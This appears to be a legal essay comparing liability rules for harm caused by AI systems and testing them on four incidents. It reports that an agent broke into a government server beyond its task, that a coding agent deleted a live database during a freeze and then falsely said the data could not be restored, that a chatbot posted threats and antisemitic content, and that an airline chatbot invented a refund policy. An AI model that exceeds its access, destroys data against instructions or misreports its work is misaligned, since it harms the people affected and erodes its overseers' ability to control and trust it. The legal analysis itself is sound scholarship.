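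The stranger an act is, the more easily a defendant can invoke the exception for unforeseeable acts, whereas under an anomaly rule strangeness helps the victim. Foreseeability depends heavily on how the court describes the kind of act. The same event is easy to foresee if described as an agent switching off the wrong equipment, but harder if described as an agent shutting off a neighbour's cold room to save electricity.

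Strict product liability is narrower still. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI built into a physical product, but probably not AI supplied purely as software. It covers death, injury and damage to private property, so it would exclude the neighbour's stock even if the agent were built into a compressor. Where the Act does not apply and nobody was at fault, the UKJT concluded, as quoted by Freshfields, that "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, including its treatment of software.

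Judges could in theory create a wider rule. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) discusses *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The mill owner was liable even though he had not known about the old shafts through which the water escaped. Later courts limited the rule to isolated escapes from land and required the type of harm to be foreseeable. According to the post, there is a case for extending the rule to AI, but this is unlikely to happen because negligence law could deal with most of the incidents reported so far.

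In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against new rules more generally. He says that societies since the printing press have repeatedly met new technologies with fear and hasty laws that tend to entrench large companies and go out of date, and that general principles of tort and contract adapt better. This is a good reason not to write today's model names or training methods into a statute. It is a weaker objection to an anomaly rule, which is itself old and general, and the general law already clearly leaves the loss with the neighbour in the cold-room case.

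### A sailor in a drydock

In vicarious liability, typical behaviour supports liability rather than counting against it. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard ship was under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. A seaman called Lane came back drunk from shore leave and turned wheels on the drydock wall, opening valves that let water into the tanks on one side. The ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall, and the drydock partly sank. The drydock's owner sued the government as Lane's employer.

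Judge Friendly held the government liable, although an older test would have excused it because Lane had not been trying to serve the Coast Guard. In his view, a business cannot fairly disown accidents that are "characteristic of its activities". Sailors were well known for drinking ashore, and they had to cross the drydock to reach their ship. It was foreseeable that one of them might damage the drydock, even if nobody could have foreseen how.

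The principle has limits. Friendly said the government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking. It also would not have been liable if Lane had recognised a security guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because that would have concerned his private life, not his work as a seaman.

Under the statistical reading of an anomaly rule, proof that agents often do a certain kind of damage is a defence, whereas under *Bushey* similar proof about sailors supported the claim. The two rules do not always conflict, because the first concerns how common the act is and the second concerns whether the risk is characteristic of the business. Turning the valves was bizarre even for a drunken sailor, but the risk that somebody in the crew would do some damage on the way back to the ship was characteristic. The cold-room shutdown was likewise very unusual for an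 agent of that kind, but a business that lets an agent control a shared plant creates a risk that the agent will switch off the wrong thing.

A legislature could therefore extend vicarious liability to AI, as Lior's proposal would. An employer is normally liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI system cannot commit one, so the legislature would have to replace that requirement. It could instead require that the act would have been a wrong if a human employee had done it. The court would then compare the AI system with a reasonable person doing the same job, which is close to the normative reading of the anomaly rule.

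Such a statute would make the wholesaler pay in the cold-room case. It would not make the developer liable, because the developer does not employ the agent in any ordinary sense. It would also work badly for tasks that no human does in the same way. An anomaly rule adds most in these two situations, and for business losses that no careless person or defective physical product has caused.

The table compares the rules, taking the anomaly rule in its normative form.

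| Rule | Trigger | Comparison class | Defendant | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly rule | An act that a well-behaved system would not do | AI systems that do the same job | Developer and deployer, jointly | The victim proves the act and the harm; the companies prove provocation and produce their logs |
| US manufacturing defect | The product departs from its intended design | The maker's own design | Maker and sellers | The victim proves the departure; care is irrelevant |
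| US malfunction doctrine | An incident of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect | Sound products of the same type | Maker and sellers | The victim rules out other sole causes but need not identify the defect |
| US design defect | The maker left out a reasonable safer design | Feasible alternative designs | Maker and sellers | The victim usually has to prove the alternative |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Less safety than a person is entitled to expect, or than the law requires | No fixed class | Manufacturer, sometimes importer or other supplier | The victim proves the defect, unless a presumption applies, such as the one for obvious malfunctions |
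| English negligence | Lack of reasonable care | A reasonable person in the defendant's position | Anyone who owed a duty and was careless | The victim proves carelessness, causation and foreseeable harm |
| Vicarious liability under *Bushey* | An employee's wrong that is characteristic of the enterprise | The risks that the enterprise creates | Employer | The victim proves the wrong and its connection with the enterprise |

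## An anomaly rule for AI applied to cases

An anomaly rule needs definite wording before anyone can test it on real accidents. The draft below is an illustration, and a legislature could reasonably change almost any part of it.

1. If an AI system does something that a well-behaved system with the same job would not do, its developer and deployer are jointly liable, however careful they were, for any resulting injury, damage to property or data, or direct financial loss, except through defamation.
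2. The court must judge the act in the light of the kind of situation the system was in, described in terms that people who run such systems could have recognised beforehand, and it is no defence that other systems often do the same.
3. The developer and deployer are not liable if they prove that the claimant or an outsider induced the act in a way that a well-behaved system with that job would not have withstood.
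4. The claimant must prove what the system did and what loss it caused, but if the companies do not produce the system's records, the court must presume that a well-behaved system would have acted differently.

| Element | Choice in the draft | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Developer and deployer jointly | Only one of them |
| Harm covered | Injury, property, data and direct financial loss | Physical harm only |
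| Class | Systems with the same job | One version, or all models |
| Standard | What a well-behaved system would do | What is usual in the class |
| Circumstances | Situations that people could recognise beforehand | The exact conditions of the accident |
| Provocation | Excuses the companies only if a well-behaved system would also have given way | Any outside cause excuses them |
| Burden of proof | The companies prove provocation and produce their records | The claimant proves everything |

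Covering financial loss is the most debatable of these choices. Courts are wary of it because one accident can cost many people money. If an agent stops the cranes in a port, every firm waiting for a container loses money. In the draft, a loss is "direct" if it falls on the person the act was aimed at, or whose property or data it affected, so the port could claim but the waiting firms could not. The draft does not cover distress alone, and a builder whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud would have to sue for defamation.

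The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill introduced in February, instead compares an AI system with a person. The developer is strictly liable if the system does something that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if done by "an adult human of sound mind". If intent matters, the court presumes that the system had the intent a person acting the same way would have had, and the developer cannot argue that AI systems have no mental states. Like the draft, the bill leaves defamation to other law.

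The bill protects developers more than the draft does. A developer is not strictly liable if the harm resulted from negligence by the user or by a company that modified the system, so the victim has to sue them instead. The developer also has a complete defence if the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same work, or if it merely performed worse than the user expected without doing anything that would be wrong if a person did it.

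### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental model internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that one of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics.

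According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Early on 19 June it found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. Smalley and Greig point out in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that it did not access individuals' medical records. The main burden on Services Australia was probably the staff time it spent in September confirming the weakness and securing the server.

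Under the draft, Services Australia would recover that cost. A well-behaved research agent reports when it cannot find a figure. OpenAI accepts in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". The weakness in the server would be no excuse, because it only gave the agent an opportunity, like an open gate. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so nobody else would share the cost.

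A statistical rule based on all models would probably give the same result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Other cases may have gone undetected, since OpenAI found this one only by reviewing what it described as billions of past runs, and other companies may not have looked.

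The result is uncertain under a statistical rule based on the version. Suppose the model broke into 20 servers in a billion runs, and only 50 of those runs involved both a missing figure and a vulnerable server. Break-ins would be extremely rare across all runs, but the model would have broken in during 40% of the runs where it had a reason and an opportunity. Only OpenAI could work out the real numbers.

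A negligence claim is uncertain for other reasons. Services Australia could argue that a careful company would not have given a model with reduced safeguards access to live websites, and OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. But courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss in negligence cases, and OpenAI could reply that no agent was known to have done this before.

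### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent still wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. He restored it himself, so he seems to have lost mainly time. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund.

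This is the easiest of the four incidents. A well-behaved coding agent does not delete a live database when its instructions forbid any change, and Masad himself wrote that this "should never be possible". The agent also produced a message saying it had panicked. A court should give such messages little weight, because a model can generate a plausible explanation unrelated to the real cause.

The statistical rules would probably also help Lemkin if the court described the act as destroying a live database. But if the court described it as ignoring an instruction, Replit could answer that AI agents do this fairly often.

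He would have a good negligence claim too. Replit had not automatically separated the databases programmers use for testing from the live ones. It began to do so within days, which suggests the precaution was reasonable. His contract with Replit might still limit what he could recover.

### Grok's posts

Grok is a chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend in 2025, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Another update went live late on July 7. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok then praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without prompting. The update was live for 16 hours.

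xAI said that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions. By experimenting with the text, its engineers traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Extremist posts therefore tended to get extremist replies.

Most people who saw the posts suffered distress or offence, which the draft does not cover. In answer to users' prompts, however, Grok published violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a political analyst in Minnesota, and instructions for picking the lock on his front door, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). If he had to change his locks or suffered a psychiatric injury, the draft would cover that loss.

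xAI would probably blame the users. Its owner, Elon Musk, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But this supports Stancil, because a well-behaved chatbot would refuse such requests. xAI could escape liability only by proving that the users had deceived Grok in a way that would have fooled a well-behaved system too. The old instructions do not count as provocation either, since they came from xAI and not from an outsider.

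Whether the posts were statistically rare depends on what they are compared with. They were rare for the same model in general, since sixteen hours is about 0.2% of a year, and rare among chatbots in general. But they may have been normal for that model under those instructions.

In a negligence claim, Stancil could point out that xAI found the harmful lines by experiment afterwards and could have run similar experiments beforehand. But distress alone is usually not enough for such a claim, so the outcome would depend largely on whether he could prove a recognised injury.

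### A refund that did not exist

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a much smaller loss. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

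Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers said customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

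Rivers decided the case in negligence, but he had almost no evidence about how careful the airline had been. The airline had not explained how its chatbot worked or how anyone had tested it. He found a lack of reasonable care essentially because the answer was wrong. That reasoning comes close to strict liability for false statements about a company's own terms.

Moffatt would also win under the draft, because a well-behaved airline chatbot does not invent a right to a refund. The statistical rules would help Moffatt less. If the chatbot was an older kind that gives fixed answers, every customer who asked the question got the same wrong reply, so the error was normal for that version. If it was a language model, the airline could argue that all such models make false statements.

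### Comparing the results

In the table, the statistical rules and strict liability are assumed to cover the same kinds of harm as the draft. Under strict liability for all AI harm, the companies behind a system pay for any such harm it causes, even if it behaved well.

| Incident | Statistical, by version | Statistical, all models | Normative (the draft) | Negligence | Strict liability for all AI harm |
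|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Uncertain | Probably recovers | Recovers | Uncertain | Recovers |
| Replit database | Probably recovers | Probably recovers | Recovers | Probably recovers, subject to the contract | Recovers |
| Grok's posts about Stancil | Depends on whether the class includes the instructions | Probably recovers | Recovers for injury or direct loss | Doubtful without a recognised injury | Recovers for injury or direct loss |
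| Air Canada's chatbot | Probably recovers nothing | Probably recovers nothing | Recovers | Recovered | Recovers |

The rule based on the version is the least predictable, because its result depends on rates that only the company knows and on how the court describes the act. The rule based on all models does better with spectacular acts, such as a break-in, but fails when the misbehaviour is common.

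Negligence law performs better than one might expect. In each of the four incidents, a more careful company might have taken a precaution: restricting a model's access to the internet, separating two databases, testing a set of instructions or checking a chatbot's answers. The draft would mainly spare victims the need to prove the company was careless, and would cover financial losses that negligence law often excludes. It changes the result most clearly in cases like the cold room, where the companies had been careful.

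A smaller reform might achieve much of this. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would add a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine to negligence. If a model acts much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm. Services Australia and Stancil would benefit. But a company that convinced the jury it had been careful would win, so the neighbour with the spoiled stock might still get nothing.

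The draft and strict liability for all AI harm give the same results for the four incidents, because all four involved bad behaviour. They give different results when a system behaves well and harm follows anyway. Suppose a hospital's system correctly recommends an operation that saves most patients but causes a stroke in one in 100. The companies behind the system would pay for every stroke under strict liability for all AI harm, but would pay nothing under the draft as long as a well-behaved system would have made the same recommendation.

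### False statements

False statements are common whether the class is all models or only the version in question. Lemkin told Fortune that all AI systems "lie" and that this is "as much a feature as a bug". That is a fair description, and it would also be a good defence under a statistical rule.

Suppose Lemkin had believed the agent and paid $40,000 to rebuild his database, although a backup existed. On the statistical reading, Replit would have to pay for the deletion, which was rare and cost little to reverse, but it could argue that the $40,000 loss resulted from an ordinary false statement. Under the draft, Replit would have to pay for both, because a well-behaved agent that doesn't know whether a backup exists looks for one or says that it doesn't know.

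The normative reading might require models never to make false statements, which nobody knows how to achieve. No court holds human employees to that standard, and a librarian who misremembers the date of a battle has not behaved badly.

The second sentence of the draft suggests a way to divide these cases. If a company's chatbot answers questions about the company's refund policy, the correct text exists and the deployer controls it, so the deployer can make the chatbot show the customer that text instead of a summary. The system can therefore behave well even if the underlying model often gets things wrong. If someone asks a general chatbot about an obscure medieval abbot, there may be no reliable text to show, and the most one can expect is that the chatbot doesn't present a guess as a fact.

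Under this division, *Moffatt* is an easy case, but many others are hard. A chatbot that summarises medical research has sources it could quote, but a patient needs a summary because the sources are too technical. Two courts might well disagree about whether a well-behaved system would have added a particular warning. The draft is weakest on false statements. A legislature might sensibly start with statements about the deployer's own prices, terms and services, and leave other false statements to negligence law.

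### Broader strict liability

The best argument for going beyond the draft is that people hurt by well-behaved AI systems are as innocent as people hurt by badly behaved ones, and often hurt as seriously. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for going beyond it for the most advanced systems, comparing their development with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, both of which already carry strict liability.

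Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is concerned mainly with disasters. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises his proposal as strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. Weil justifies the punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* on the grounds that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. A developer that could never pay for such a disaster has too little financial reason to prevent it.

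Weil would therefore make the developer pay earlier, after smaller accidents. In a simplified example, an agent damages a waterworks, and repairs cost $1 million. Experts estimate that one in 10,000 such failures would poison a city and do $100 billion of harm. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 billion ÷ 10,000, or $10 million per failure. The court would add $10 million in punitive damages to the $1 million, so that the developer would pay the full expected cost while it still could.

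The draft only makes companies pay for damage already done, and a bankrupt company pays little. Weil's approach addresses this gap, but the figure of one in 10,000 would be largely guesswork, and an estimate ten times higher would raise the punitive damages to $100 million. Developers might also prevent the small accidents that trigger punitive damages without making the disaster less likely.

Weil has also supported a narrower rule. In a press release by the Rhode Island General Assembly (2025), he called an earlier version of the state's bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly". That version protected people who had not used the system and, like the later one, exempted the developer from liability if the system had met the human standard of care.

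The opposite view is that any new liability would be premature. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answers Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who argued for a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Frazier fears that a patchwork of state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers, and thinks the norms for AI are still too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. His point about norms is a serious objection to the draft, under which judges would have to say what a well-behaved system does. It is a weaker objection to strict liability for all AI harm, which does not need such a norm. It also matters less in the Replit case, because people did not need years of experience with AI to know that an agent should not wipe a live database during a freeze.

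### Testing and disclosure

The draft gives companies a reason to test because they have to pay whether or not they knew of the danger. A bad test result barely worsens a company's legal position and may help prevent the next claim.

Disclosure is a bigger problem. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in internally by 12 August 2026, but told Services Australia only on 10 September, in an e-mail to an address meant for tips from the public. In that e-mail, which Information Age quotes, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The statement that Gibson reports, from later in September, lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but a victim who relied on the e-mail would have underestimated the damage.

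Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that hardly anyone else can discover. This objection applies fully to the draft, because its rule about missing records helps only people who have already sued, and people who haven't heard of a break-in won't sue over it.

One remedy is to increase the damages for incidents that a company hides. Let *L* be the loss and *q* the probability that the victim finds out without being told. Disclosure costs the company *L*, and silence costs it *qL* on average. If courts multiply the damages by *m* when a company stays silent, silence costs *qmL* on average, so disclosure is cheaper whenever *m* is greater than 1/*q*. For example, if victims would discover one incident in five on their own, the damages for a hidden incident would have to exceed five times the loss.

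However, the multiplier would punish a company for concealing what it found, so it would not reach a company that never reviews its old runs. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough, and that public bodies or independent experts must have the power to make sure developers investigate. The draft would also need someone other than the developer to require such reviews.

### Insurance

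Liability for AI is harder to insure than liability for dog bites. Some American insurers have begun to exclude AI from general business policies, and standard wording for excluding generative AI became available to them in January 2026. A strict liability rule is worth much less to victims if the small firm that owes them damages is uninsured.

The main reason for caution is that all copies of a model can fail at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a loss of $50,000. The expected total is $5 million a year, whether the agents fail independently or together. If the failures are independent, there will be about 100 in a typical year and almost never more than 130, so an insurer with $6.5 million can be fairly sure of paying everyone. If all the agents fail together, there will be no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million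 of claims in the other, so the insurer needs about 77 times as much money available.

Dogs are close to the independent case, because one dog's misbehavior does not affect the others. AI systems are often closer to the second case. A single update to Grok, for example, affected the chatbot's replies all over X for 16 hours. Insurers could respond by limiting how much coverage they sell for any one version, and the largest losses might need a common fund like the one for nuclear accidents.

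The industry association TechNet (2026) criticised the Rhode Island bill on similar grounds, saying it would create open-ended liability that is hard to "predict, mitigate, or insure against". It thought courts would struggle to distinguish a mere failure of capability from conduct that would be wrong in a person. It wanted defences for companies that take reasonable care, keep up with the state of the art or follow recognised safety frameworks.

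Such defences would lower premiums, mainly by leaving more losses with victims. In the cold-room case, they would probably excuse both companies. TechNet's complaint about unclear lines is stronger. It also applies to the draft, because insurers cannot easily predict what a court will think a well-behaved agent would have done. Strict liability for all AI harm has a clearer trigger. It would bring more claims than the draft, but insurers are often better at pricing frequent, well-defined losses than rare, disputed ones.

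### The cost of a claim

Moffatt had no lawyer, and the tribunal decided the claim without an oral hearing. The written evidence was mostly a screenshot, some e-mails and the price of the tickets. A procedure like this makes a claim for a few hundred dollars worthwhile, and the draft would work well in it when the misbehaviour is obvious.

Other cases could cost far more. If the parties disagree about whether a well-behaved agent would have deleted a folder, each may hire an expert to test the agent against competing agents. If an expert costs $30,000, a customer who has lost $5,000 of work will not sue, whatever the liability rule. A large company would also have good reason to fight one small claim if thousands of customers had similar ones.

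Strict liability for all AI harm would avoid that argument, because the customer would have to prove only the harm and its cause. Proving the cause can be expensive too. If Lemkin had also been editing his database that week, someone would have had to establish which records he deleted himself. TechNet similarly objected that the Rhode Island bill's causation requirement would be inherently difficult to apply to AI. The logs would settle many such disputes, though a broad rule would need the same duty to produce them.

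A public list of clear violations could make the draft cheaper to use, because a claimant who proved a listed violation would not need an expert. The list might include deleting live data against an explicit instruction, bypassing another organisation's access controls and misstating the deployer's own prices or terms. The companies could still defend themselves by proving provocation. These examples would directly cover three of the four incidents, and threats against a named person could be added to cover Stancil's.
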